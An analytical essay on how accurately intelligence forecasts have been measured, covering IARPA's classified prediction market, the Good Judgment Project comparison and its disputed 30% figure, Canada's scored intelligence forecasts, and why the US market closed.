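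To separate this from bias, they compared each reader's imputations with other readers' personal forecasts, which could not have influenced that reader. The average correlation was 0.26, against 0.43 when both numbers came from the same reader. Squaring these correlations gives the shares of variation explained, about 7% and 18%, so bias could account for roughly 12% of the variation in the imputations (11% using the rounded figures).

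This is a good answer to the concern raised by the average correlation of 0.52, but readers differed widely. The correlation between a reader's own forecasts and imputations was 0.15 for one reader and 0.73 for another. These figures are imprecise because each reader had only 26 to 65 questions, but the reader with the 0.73 correlation may well have been reporting personal opinions much of the time.

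Lehner and Stastny also disputed that an imputation could be right or wrong, because an analyst who writes "fair chance" may have no number in mind. They had therefore measured the reports "as those reports were understood by readers". They argued that if readers projected their own views onto the text, that would help explain why the reports did worse and would not invalidate the finding. They agreed with Mandel that they had no evidence that the imputations were reliable. They did not address his finding that the readers' own forecasts matched the market's.

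Their defence supports only a narrower claim. The data support the conclusion that market prices were more accurate than these five people's interpretations of the reports, which is useful to know because officials also act on their interpretations of reports. The data do not establish that the traders knew more than the people who wrote the reports, or that combining many opinions made the market accurate. Later writers have not always distinguished these claims. Samotin and colleagues, in their main text, treat the market's superiority over traditional reports as an established finding. *Comparing Top Forecasters and Domain Experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) is more careful, and notes that it is unclear how well the readers separated their own views from their imputations.

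The reports may also have been more useful than their forecasts. In 153 cases readers moved their own forecast towards the imputed probability, and became more accurate in only 72 of them. In 37 cases they moved away from it, and became more accurate in 32. One reader started at 60%, took the report to imply 75%, and finished at 25%. Stastny and Lehner suggest that such readers learned from a report's analysis while rejecting its conclusion. The readers had also just thought about recent events, which may have helped them as much as the analysis did.

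### How cleared readers disagreed

The study also contains rare evidence about how cleared people interpret the same classified text. Two or more readers imputed a probability on 83 questions, and on 22 of those, more than a quarter, their answers differed by at least 0.5. For example, one reader might conclude that a report implied a 20% chance and another that it implied 70%. If the event happened, the report's Brier score would be 0.64 using the first reader's figure and 0.09 using the second's.

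The true disagreement is probably greater, because small panels have less opportunity to disagree and a single reader has none. Access rules kept the panels small, and the few eligible readers had demanding jobs. No question had all five readers. Seventeen had four, 26 had three, 40 had two and 16 had only one. The small and uneven panels also prevented Stastny and Lehner from testing whether clearly written reports were more accurate.

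A similar problem would arise if a classified finding had to settle a forecasting question. Suppose the question is whether a government test will find that an AI model gives novices "substantial" uplift, and the written finding is that the model "could meaningfully assist some low-skilled actors". The resolver has to decide whether that counts as a yes. If only one cleared person makes that decision, nobody will know whether a colleague would have disagreed.

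Having more people read each report would make the judgments more reliable. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems against the US agencies' standards for good analysis. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single person's scores was 0.37. It rose to 0.50 for the average of two people, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for all 15, and Marcoci and colleagues recommended at least three. The scorers were humanities postgraduates without experience of intelligence work, and they were judging the quality of reasoning, not whether a text meant yes or no. The exact figures may therefore not apply to a cleared panel, but three is a sensible minimum.

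If each panel member independently has a 75% chance of choosing the answer that most cleared readers would choose, the majority of a three-member panel will choose it 84% of the time, and the majority of a five-member panel 90%. Adding members would probably help real panels less, since people from the same office are likely to misread a phrase in the same way. Asking members to write down their answers before any discussion would at least show how far they disagree, and a split panel would be a good reason to void the question.

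The dispute over imputation also suggests that panel members should not forecast the question themselves. Even by Lehner and Stastny's low estimate, readers' own opinions affected how they interpreted a report. A panel member who has forecast an 80% chance of yes for months is a poor choice to decide whether "could meaningfully assist" counts as a yes.

Officials could catch ambiguity in a test result before it is final by asking a few cleared colleagues whether the draft means yes or no. Lehner and Stastny recommend a similar check for analysts, who would give a draft to several readers, ask what probability it implies, and tighten the language if the answers vary.

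## IARPA's public tournaments and the comparison with cleared analysts

While cleared staff were trading on the ICPM, IARPA was paying outside researchers to find better ways of combining forecasts. Its Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE) included a public tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 and relied on volunteers without clearances. In the third year, the volunteers and the cleared staff forecast many of the same events. That comparison is the usual source for the claim that amateurs beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%.

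### Five teams and thousands of volunteers

IARPA's call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), started from the problem that analysts often have to forecast important events with little numerical data, and usually do so alone or in small groups. IARPA hired five competing teams to look for better methods. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* lists the prime contractors as George Mason University, the University of California, Berkeley, and three engineering contractors, though participants describe all five teams as university-based.

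Each team recruited its own forecasters and chose its own methods. IARPA gave all five teams the same questions, determined the correct answers and scored the forecasts, so no team could raise its score by interpreting its own forecasts generously.

The Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years. The project recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and started with 2,246 people in September 2011. Participants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. They were amateurs in that forecasting was not their job, but they were not a random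 sample of the public.

The project also randomly assigned its volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability. Both teamwork and training made forecasts more accurate. After the first year it put 60 of the best performers into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. They then beat every other group by a wide margin, whereas they should have fallen back towards the average if their first-year scores had been mostly luck. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) leaves open how much of their success came from talent and how much from the flattering label.

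By the end of the second year, the project's best formulas had Brier scores about 40% lower than the other teams', which researchers in this field call "40% more accurate."

### Writing and settling the questions

The intelligence agencies selected the questions, which ranged from the price of Brent crude oil to clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. Most were yes/no, and some had three to five possible outcomes. A question stayed open for 102 days on average, though one lasted two days and another more than a year.

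One first-year question was whether Silvio Berlusconi, then Italy's prime minister, would resign, lose re-election or a confidence vote, "or otherwise vacate office" before 1 January 2012. The last phrase covers cases the question's writers might not have thought to list, such as death in office. Berlusconi announced on 8 November 2011 that he would step down once parliament had passed budget measures. He resigned on 12 November and stayed on as caretaker until his successor took over four days later. All these dates fall before the deadline, so the answer was yes whichever one counts as his leaving office. If the deadline had been 10 November, people could have disagreed about whether an announced resignation counted.

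Tetlock and colleagues' account of the tournament mentions no disputed answers or appeals procedure, so it is unclear how IARPA handled such disputes. Because a single resolver ruled for all five teams, a bad ruling would have distorted their scores more than their ranking. IARPA continued to use tightly written questions in later contests. In IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge 2*, which offered $250,000 in prizes, the answer options covered every outcome without overlapping.

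### 0.15 against 0.23

In the tournament's third year, 139 of its 161 questions also appeared on the ICPM. Seth Goldstein of IARPA and three colleagues compared the two sets of forecasts in a 2015 case study for MITRE. The Good Judgment Project's best method scored about 0.15 and the ICPM about 0.23. Before rounding, the project's score was 34.7% lower.

Both figures are daily Brier scores averaged first over the days each question was open and then over the questions. Each daily score is for the forecast that stood on that day. ACE used the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not.

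AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* calculates that giving even odds to every option would have scored 0.53 on the second year's questions, so both systems did much better than uninformed guessing. If Goldstein and colleagues used the same scale, a forecaster could score 0.15 on yes/no questions by giving the eventual answer a 73% chance every day, or 0.23 by giving it a 66% chance.

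Daily averaging rewards speed. In the second year, untrained volunteers working alone averaged 0.46 for forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.26 for those made in its last. Superforecasters improved from 0.25 to 0.07. Someone who reacts to decisive news on the day it breaks scores nearly perfectly for many days, while a market price that nobody updates keeps scoring badly. The ICPM's thin trading was therefore a particular handicap under this measure.

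The measure has a subtler flaw, which technicalities and colleagues point out in their review of studies comparing forecasters with experts. It does not always reward honesty. Take an invented question that stays open for at most two days. The event has a 20% chance of happening on the first day, which would close the question, and a 20% chance of happening on the second. The honest forecast on the first morning is 40%. But if the question closes early, that forecast makes up the whole of the question's score, and otherwise only half. The forecaster should therefore choose q to minimise

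0.2(1 − q)² + ½[0.2(1 − q)² + 0.6q²] = 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.3q²

which is smallest at q = 50%. Questions of the form "Will this happen by June?" all have this bias towards yes. The Good Judgment Project's poll forecasters were competing on this measure and could have learned to exploit it. ICPM traders earned points under the logarithmic market rule, which has no such quirk, so they had no reason to. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this contributed to the gap.

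### How 34.7% became a claim about superforecasters

The 30% figure predates the case study. On 1 November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, wrote that its top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better" than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, note that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions, or at most 27, had closed by then. They do not know what Ignatius saw, but suggest it may have been data from the previous year. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting, attributed the column to a leak in a comment on a review by technicalities and colleagues, and added that the agencies never denied the figure.

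In *What I've Learned from the Good Judgment Project*, Campbell (2015) recalls first hearing of the project in April 2014, from an NPR report about 3,000 "average people" making probability estimates, and then joining its fourth season.

The case study's winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters, so its 34.7% figure, though close to 30%, did not supply the missing evidence. A 2017 article by Mellers and other members of the project nevertheless cited the study as showing that superforecasters had beaten US intelligence analysts by roughly 30%. Karvetski's (2021) white paper for Good Judgment, *Superforecasters*, again gave the superforecasters an edge of "over 30%".

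Technicalities and colleagues made the same mistake in the first version of their review, in March 2022, even though they were criticising the claim. Oliver, a commenter who had checked the project's data, objected that the case study contained no separate score for superforecasters. After some argument, Good Judgment confirmed this. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler also conceded that imprecise language on the company's website had added to the confusion.

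### A poll against a market

The more serious objection is that the case study compared a poll with a market. Its other results look quite different from the famous one:

| Good Judgment Project forecasts | Accuracy compared with the ICPM |
|---|---|
| Best poll formula | 34.7% lower Brier score |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| Average of forecasters | Notably worse |
| Superforecasters alone | Not tested |

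Goldstein and colleagues called the best formula "All Surveys Logit". It takes the latest forecasts from selected poll participants and gives more weight to people with better records, more expertise and a promising psychological profile. It then pushes the combined forecast away from 50%, which researchers call extremizing. One common way to do this turns a probability p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

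where a is greater than 1. With a at 2, a combined forecast of 70% becomes 84%. The reasoning is that each person holds only part of the evidence. If hundreds of people with different information all lean towards yes, together they have better grounds for confidence than any one of them.

Tetlock and colleagues estimate that statistics of this kind improved accuracy in the tournament by 35% over an unweighted average, against about 10% each for recruitment, training and teamwork. That 35% is as large as the whole lead over the ICPM. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first was measured against an average and the second against a market. Still, they make it plausible that a better formula would have closed much of the gap for the cleared analysts. Nobody appears to have tried one on the same questions.

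Goldstein and colleagues also chose which method to compare with the ICPM after the results were known. They used the most accurate of about twenty that the project had tried, and picking the best of twenty this way slightly overstates its accuracy. They answered that several other methods came within 2% of it, which is convincing, since an error of that size hardly matters beside a gap of 34.7%.

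Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler reply to the main objection with a result from the project's fourth year. That year the project ran a prediction market for superforecasters only, which did not differ significantly in accuracy from All Surveys Logit on the same questions. If All Surveys Logit beat the ICPM one year and a market of superforecasters matched All Surveys Logit the next, a market of uncleared people might also have beaten the ICPM.

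This chain of comparisons may hold, but it joins two years with different questions, and failing to find a difference between two methods is weaker evidence than showing that they are equal. Even if it does hold, it compares the top 2% of one crowd with all the participants in another. A fair comparison would have used the ICPM's best traders, but they never had a market of their own.

### Specialities, effort and secrets

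The two crowds differed in more than their clearances. Ruhl doubts that the ICPM measured expert opinion at all, because analysts tend to specialise and could trade on questions outside their field. This weakens the claim that generalists beat experts, but it matters less to the narrower question of whether access to secrets helps, since a cleared generalist can still read some of them. The self-selection that Mandel pointed out in *Too Soon to Tell* could even have favoured the ICPM.

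Effort is harder to judge. The project paid volunteers $150 in the first year and $250 in the second if they forecast at least 25 questions that year, regardless of accuracy. Most ICPM participants traded only occasionally and had other work to do. Oliver lists pay, the formula and the secrecy heuristic, which might have led analysts to trust classified reports too much, among several possible explanations for the gap. He argues that nobody has separated these effects.

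If payments or misplaced faith in secrets explained most of the 34.7%, the project's prediction market should also have beaten the ICPM, because its traders presumably received the same payments and had no secrets to overrate. It did only about as well. This is limited evidence, since thin trading or some hidden strength of the analysts could have masked those effects, but it makes the formula the most likely main cause.

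The tie is also the study's best evidence about the value of classified information. Both groups used markets and forecast the same events, and the group with clearances had no clear advantage. The classified information may have added little, or it may have added a lot but the analysts' lower effort cancelled it out. Telling which would require knowing which traders had read which reports, and no such records are public. Even the list of the 139 shared questions is missing, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler. The Good Judgment Project's forecasts are free to download, so outsiders can check only that side of the comparison.

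### Why the result does not extend to secret answers

The comparison included only questions that IARPA could resolve publicly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* criticises the tournaments for favouring questions that were easy to write and resolve over those that mattered to policy. This selection was sensible for measuring accuracy, but it also excluded the questions on which a security clearance should help most.

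A tie between public forecasters and cleared analysts on a question like Berlusconi's resignation is no reason to expect a tie on the number of working warheads in Norland. Italian newspapers reported every defection from Berlusconi's coalition, and an intercepted phone call might have given an analyst a few days' warning. For the warheads, nearly all the useful evidence could be classified, which would leave an uncleared forecaster with old estimates and guesses about the country's uranium supply.

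Secrecy would also interfere with the winning method, All Surveys Logit, which needs each forecaster's past scores to set the weights and a large set of settled questions to choose how far to extremize. An agency that settled questions in secret and never released the answers could calculate the weights internally, but the volunteers would get no feedback. If the agency did not calculate the weights either, an organiser would have to borrow them from public questions and assume that people who are good at predicting elections are also good at predicting weapons programmes. The superforecasters kept their lead from one year to the next on public questions of the same kind, which does not test that assumption.

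Extremizing could do harm in a crowd of cleared analysts, because it works when people hold different pieces of evidence. If 50 analysts all lean towards yes because they have read the same report, their agreement adds almost nothing, and raising their 70% forecast to 84% would be overconfident. Samotin and colleagues note that the agencies struggled to adopt ACE's methods, so the problem may never have come up.

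### FOCUS and simulated worlds

IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* describes a later programme to improve counterfactual forecasts, which are statements about what would have happened under different circumstances. The true outcomes are hidden because those circumstances never occurred. Agencies make such forecasts whenever they review a failure. A review might conclude that analysts would have foreseen an invasion if they had questioned one assumption, and that conclusion then becomes advice for the next crisis. IARPA found little research on whether such conclusions are usually right.

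The historical record can't settle counterfactual questions, because history happened only once. IARPA therefore had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. A simulation can be rerun from the same point with one decision changed, so a resolver can look up what would have happened.

IARPA's descriptions of FOCUS do not name the scoring rule or the organisation that held the simulation results. The design suggests that whoever ran the simulations could see the answers and kept them from the forecasters until the forecasts were in.

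*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses a similar arrangement to test AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete over many turns. The forecaster receives a fixed report on the state of the game and gives probabilities for what will happen later. The software then continues the game and scores the forecasts. For causal questions, it runs paired worlds, one with an intervention. One such question might be whether a city would have survived if its ruler had built walls 50 turns earlier.

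Simulations also allow better scoring than the real world does. From one real event, a researcher cannot tell how much of a Brier score came from a poor forecast and how much from luck. If a simulation includes some randomness, the researcher can run the altered version 1,000 times. If the city survives in 300 of those runs, its true chance of survival is about 30%, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The researcher can then compare the forecast with that chance, and could learn more about a forecaster from a dozen questions scored this way than from a dozen real events.

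The forecaster in such a test, like an uncleared person forecasting a classified fact, cannot check the answer at the time, although someone else has it. But the operator of a simulation can publish the complete record afterwards, and others can confirm it by running the same software. An agency that resolves a question about Norland's warheads may be unable to publish anything, and its file is only an estimate, whereas the game's software contains the exact position of every unit.

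Simulations can therefore show whether people forecast well when the answer is hidden, but only in worlds whose rules a programmer wrote. Someone who does well at Freeciv may understand causes or may just have a lot of experience with the game.

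## Canada's scoring of forecasts inside classified reports

Canada has published far more than the United States about the accuracy of forecasts in its intelligence reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, part of the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. David Mandel is the psychologist who later criticised the US test of the ICPM. Alan Barnes directed the division that made the forecasts.

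### Numbers behind the words

Barnes had his analysts record probabilities, so nobody had to infer them from the reports, as readers in the US test did. Mandel explained in *Canadian Perspectives* (2009) that the analysts first picked a number out of ten and then translated it into words. "Very unlikely" meant 1/10 and "almost certain" meant 9/10. The scale had nine permitted values: 0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10. The numbers appeared in internal versions of the reports but not in the finished ones.

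Officials therefore saw only the words, and might have understood them differently. Mandel (2015), in *Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts From the Intelligence Consumer's Perspective*, rescored the forecasts using the numbers experiment participants gave for the same phrases, and accuracy was no lower. This is reassuring about the typical reader, but he used the median number for each phrase, which hides any disagreement between individual readers.

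The scores also measure the division's forecasting more than any one person's, because an analyst wrote each forecast, a manager reviewed it, and colleagues and other officials often commented on the draft.

### From 3,881 judgments to 1,514 scores

Analysts and their managers sorted the judgments in each report into three types. An unconditional forecast states that something will or will not happen, a conditional forecast depends on another event, and an explanatory judgment concerns the cause of something. Mandel and Barnes scored only unconditional forecasts, and counted forecasts repeated within a report only once.

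| Step | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| All judgments | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| After removing 30 team forecasts and 18 with missing data | 1,514 |

The forecasts without numbers used words such as "could" or "might", which the division considered too vague to translate.

Two subject matter experts from outside the division decided whether each event had happened. They divided the forecasts between them, but both judged the same 50 and agreed on 90% of those. Random yes-or-no guesses would have agreed about half the time. With so small a sample, the result is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 79% to 96%. Still, the US test had no such check, which Mandel criticised in *Too Soon to Tell*.

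Mandel and Barnes do not state in the article's main text which sources the coders used or whether the coders knew the forecast probabilities. The wording of the forecasts revealed the probabilities. One published example, edited to remove sensitive details, calls it "very unlikely" that either of two countries will decide to launch an offensive war within six months. To hide the probability, someone would have had to delete the opening words and show the coders only the event.

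A coder who knew the analysts thought war very unlikely might be quicker to classify a border clash as something less than war. If coders got 5% of the outcomes wrong in the analysts' favour, all on forecasts of 10% or 90%, each mistake would replace a Brier score of 0.81 with 0.01. The true average would then be about 0.114 instead of the published 0.074, but it would still be a good score.

The missing information about sources is a bigger problem for anyone interested in secret facts. News reports can show whether a war began, but they may not show whether a government secretly decided to start one and then changed its mind. If the coders relied on the news, they would have recorded that no such decision was made. The study therefore shows that an agency can score secret forecasts, but it doesn't show that the agency's coders could determine secret facts.

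### The ambiguous fifth

Of the 1,943 forecasts with numbers, 381, about a fifth, had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was imprecise and the evidence was mixed. The coders labelled these "partial occurrence", "partial nonoccurrence" or "unknown", and Mandel and Barnes in effect voided them by leaving them out of the main results.

As a check, they added these forecasts back in, counting the outcomes as 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5 respectively. The average Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.090. This scoring is reasonable if an event half happened, but lenient if the event either happened or didn't and the coder could not tell which. A 90% forecast scores 0.16 against an outcome of 0.5. If the event was equally likely to have happened or not, the expected score is the average of 0.01 and 0.81, or 0.41. Scoring all the ambiguous cases this way would raise the overall average to roughly 0.13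 to 0.14.

The problem persisted in a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), in which Mandel and Barnes could code only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts.

### Accurate but too cautious

About 94% of the 1,514 forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Mandel and Barnes also measured discrimination, the ability to separate events that happen from those that do not. Across all pairs of one event that happened and one that did not, the analysts gave the higher probability to the one that happened about 94% of the time, counting ties as half. Senior analysts did somewhat better than junior ones (95% against 91%), and forecasts that the coders rated easier did better than those they rated harder (97% against 91%).

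The average Brier score can be split into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration index

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of all events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared distance between that overall share and the share of events that happened at each probability level. The calibration index is the average squared distance between each stated probability and the share of events that happened at that level. The forecasts explained about 76% of the variation in outcomes, which is discrimination (0.182) divided by uncertainty (0.240).

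In 2009, Mandel presented an earlier analysis of the division's forecasts up to October 2006. It found a calibration index of 0.014, but the forecasts explained only about 58% of the variation. The analysts may have improved, or events may have become easier to predict. The coders also set aside 11% of forecasts as ambiguous in the earlier analysis and 20% in the full study, which could have removed some of the harder cases.

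Mandel, Barnes and Richards (2014) studied a somewhat different set of 1,422 forecasts, including some from reports by interdepartmental committees, in *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts*, a technical report for Canada's defence research agency. They also found good calibration and discrimination, with underconfidence as the main bias.

Underconfidence means that probabilities were too close to 50%. In the 1,514 forecasts the average shortfall was 7.6 percentage points, and it was larger for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policy. The result for harder forecasts is surprising because people are usually more overconfident on hard questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts were cautious because they had to defend their judgments to managers and sceptical officials. Training may also contribute. Mandel and Tetlock (2018)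 complain in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that it warns analysts about overconfidence and virtually ignores underconfidence.

The analysts rarely gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, though, so they were not simply being cautious. Manger and van der Weide examined 105 assessments by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces and found many more 50–50 answers (RIEAS's *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies*, 2025).

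### Correcting a 75% forecast

To correct the underconfidence, Mandel and Barnes extremized the forecasts by raising the odds of each one to a power. They tried powers from 1 to 3, and 2.2 gave the best calibration. For example, a 75% forecast has odds of 3 to 1, which become about 11 to 1, or 92%, when raised to the power of 2.2. The nearest value on the division's scale is 90%.

Suppose that analysts give 100 events a 75% chance and 90 of them happen (invented figures). Correcting the forecasts to 90% improves the average Brier score from 0.1125 to 0.09, but worsens the score for each event that doesn't happen from 0.56 to 0.81. The correction improves the average only if more than 82.5% of such events happen.

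Across the 1,514 forecasts, rounding the corrected values to the division's own scale reduced the calibration index from 0.016 to 0.0021. Mandel and Barnes chose the correction using the same forecasts on which they measured this improvement, so future forecasts would probably benefit less. The rounding also turns 90% into 100%, and an official who hears "certain" may stop preparing for the alternative. A slightly better average score does not justify that risk.

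They warn other organisations against copying the correction without studying their own forecasts first. On the ICPM, for example, prices between 60% and 80% were already far too high, and the formula would raise a price of 70% to 87%. Officials who know that a unit is too cautious may also be adjusting its forecasts in their heads already, so the formula would lead them to correct twice.

### Comparing calibration across countries

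The Canadian forecasts look much better calibrated than those from either US source. The square root of the index gives the typical gap between the stated probability and how often events happened.

| Forecasts | Number | Calibration index | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian reports | 1,514 | 0.016 | 13 points |
| ICPM prices | 99 | 0.047 | 22 points |
| US reports, as readers understood them | 99 | 0.097 | 31 points |

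Small samples inflate the index, because events that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster rates at 70% will not happen exactly 70% of the time. With 99 questions, the inflation is less than 0.01, too small to explain the whole difference.

Question difficulty might explain the low calibration index. Suppose half of a unit's forecasts concern obvious matters, on which it correctly says 0% or 100%. These add nothing to the index, so an index of 0.032 on the other half becomes 0.016 overall. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that over half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01. About 96% also looked less than a year ahead. The coders rated 55% of the forecasts as harder, but Tetlock and Mellers ask, "Harder than what?" The coders also rated them after the events, when an outcome can seem more predictable than it was.

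Canadian analysts wrote their own forecasts and could choose claims they felt able to support. In the US test, researchers wrote the questions, and a report's authors might never have chosen to forecast whether a clash would kill 100 people in a week.

The Canadian forecasts' uncertainty figure of 0.240 depends partly on how analysts phrased them, so it may not mean that the forecasts were hard. The figure implies that about 40% or about 60% of the events happened, compared with 18% in the US test. But an analyst who expects a quiet border to stay quiet can call war very unlikely or continued peace almost certain. If peace holds, only the second event happened. A division that used both phrasings equally could have an event rate of 50% while forecasting only that things would stay the same.

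The analysts separated events from non-events well even on the forecasts that coders rated harder. In the follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes found no support for the idea that easy topics explained most of the skill. The "key judgments" that analysts highlighted at the start of reports were as accurate as the rest, so trivial remarks deep in the reports are unlikely to have produced the good scores. These findings don't make the Canadian and US questions comparable, however.

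Tetlock and Mellers note that the best teams in IARPA's tournament achieved Brier scores similar to Canada's over similar periods. On the tournament's doubled scale, Canada's 0.074 becomes 0.148, almost the same as the Good Judgment Project's 0.15, but the match means little because the project's score was averaged over daily forecasts on different questions.

### What Canada released and what an auditor could check

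The Government of Canada's *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2020) is an open dataset covering all 1,514 forecasts. For each forecast, it includes the probability, outcome and Brier score, the analyst's experience, and the forecast's rated difficulty, importance and time frame. The dataset's description lists no field for the forecast's wording, so anyone can recalculate the scores without learning which country a forecast was about.

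According to Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, few other agencies could publish something similar because most do not track their accuracy. Mandel recalled in the magazine Policy Options that Barnes was already recording outcomes for quality control before the research began.

Outsiders can check the study's arithmetic, but not whether events coded as non-occurrences really failed to occur or whether the coders were right to call 381 outcomes ambiguous. They also cannot tell which mistakes mattered. The study period includes the Arab uprisings of early 2011, but nobody can use the dataset to look up what the division forecast for Egypt or Libya. The average Brier score would not reveal a major miss either, because giving a 10% chance to a revolution that then happened would raise it by only about 0.0005.

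A cleared auditor from outside the secretariat could fill some of these gaps. They could draw a random sample of forecasts, confirm from the original reports that the probabilities predate the events, and have new coders judge the outcomes without seeing the probabilities. If they rechecked 150 outcomes and found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 2%. They should also sample the excluded forecasts, since a unit can improve its score by calling its failures ambiguous. The auditor could then publish the error rate, a corrected Brier score and the types of source the coders used, without releasing any forecasts. Barnes could not be the auditor because he ran the division and reviewed the ratings of difficulty and importance.

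Even a perfect audit could count a useful warning as a mistake. Analysts quoted by MITRE object that officials may read a forecast and prevent the event it predicted. This was probably a smaller problem for Canadian forecasts about the Middle East than it would be for American ones, because Canada had less power to change what happened there.

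## Why the classified market closed and what replaced it

In Canada, the manager who directed the analysts also kept their scores. The ICPM never had a manager with both roles, and it closed in 2020 after about ten years.

### How the market lost its home

IARPA funds research and does not run permanent services, so the market needed what officials call a transition partner, an agency that would take it over and get its forecasts into intelligence reports. The National Intelligence Council took on this role but later withdrew. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that IARPA's leaders then decided that operating a finished system was outside their mandate, and the funding expired. Nobody appears to have published the Council's reasons for withdrawing.

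The closure attracted so little notice that Ciocca and colleagues still listed no shutdown year for the market in June 2022, although Horowitz co-wrote both their paper and the study that dates the closure to 2020. That date is probably right, since The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* reported in April 2021 that US intelligence agencies had no active forecasting tournaments.

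One interviewee estimated that finished reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times, which would mean that participants made at least 9,500 forecasts for every citation. The interviewee suggested that citations were rare because prices were hard to cite under the agencies' rules for documenting evidence. A report can refer to a cable or an intercept, but a price comes from trades by people who may not have recorded their reasons.

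Other US forecasting programmes ended similarly. Ciocca and colleagues blame what Defense Department insiders call the "valley of death", the gap between a research prototype and a tool that somebody has the budget and the duty to run. Several programmes had advanced the science without a particular user in mind. Better probabilities are also harder to showcase than hardware such as a stealth aircraft.

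### What 25 insiders blamed

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals for half an hour each between June 2021 and May 2022. They included regional analysts, military planners and ambassadors, and the median interviewee had spent 12 years in government. The researchers took five possible explanations from earlier scholarship and recorded which ones each person's answers supported. Most people's answers supported more than one.

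| Explanation for the market's limited use | Interviewees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics: analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them | 15 | 60% |
| Lack of interest: decision-makers did not find numerical probabilities useful | 14 | 56% |
| Doubts about accuracy: people did not know how well the platforms had performed | 12 | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 2 | 8% |
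| Lack of transparency | 2 | 8% |

The order of the top three means little, since only three people separate first place from third. The gap between the top three and the other two is too large to be chance.

Some of the bureaucratic resistance was self-protection. A market gives a junior analyst's trade the same weight as a senior one's, and it leaves a record of who was wrong. One interviewee could understand why "mid-level bureaucrats would be very apprehensive about this". Another thought agencies would adopt such tools only if a law required it. Sixty percent of interviewees wanted to require analysts to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement, but others expected such a rule to lead to box-ticking.

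The complaint about lack of interest was mostly that the forecasts answered questions nobody senior was asking. One interviewee said that most high-stakes decisions do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Some clearly do. If evacuating an embassy needlessly does a third as much harm as failing to evacuate before an attack, the ambassador should leave when the chance of an attack is above 25%, which means staying at 20% and leaving at 40%. Samotin and colleagues also cite experiments in which finer probabilities changed national security professionals' decisions.

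A harder problem is that officials often ask questions no resolver could settle, such as whether China will become more aggressive. Steven Rieber, who oversaw forecasting at IARPA, described a partial remedy to The Economist. Forecasters estimate how likely a visible event would be if China were becoming more aggressive, and how likely it would be otherwise. In an invented example, forecasters put the chance of growing aggression at 30%. They think the probability that China will seize a certain island by a set deadline is 20% if it is growing more aggressive and 2% if it is not. A seizure would raise their estimate of growing aggression from 30% to 81%. If the deadline passed without one, the estimate would fall only to 26%, so the method needs a cluster of such questions.

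Analysts had some reason to doubt the market's accuracy. Stastny and Lehner's comparison of the market with intelligence reports did not appear until 2018, so for most of the time the market was running, analysts had little published evidence that its prices were accurate. Even that study left the question open, as Mandel's reanalysis showed. One interviewee thought the agencies had tried too early, before Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* made the idea familiar.

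The two low figures are weaker evidence than they look. The study's key question was how to get new forecasting initiatives "past the R&D stage" and make them permanent. That wording is likely to draw answers about budgets, sponsors and offices, so someone who found the software annoying might not have mentioned it. Samotin and colleagues note that people might have developed stronger views about usability if they had used the platforms more.

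The sample was also unusual. The researchers recruited people they knew through forecasting projects or academic work, along with colleagues some of those people suggested. All 25 already knew about the platforms, so the study lacks analysts who had never heard of the ICPM and could have helped explain why it didn't spread. It also relies on insiders' beliefs about what went wrong, which may be mistaken. Samotin and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest that the agencies run a larger classified survey of their own staff.

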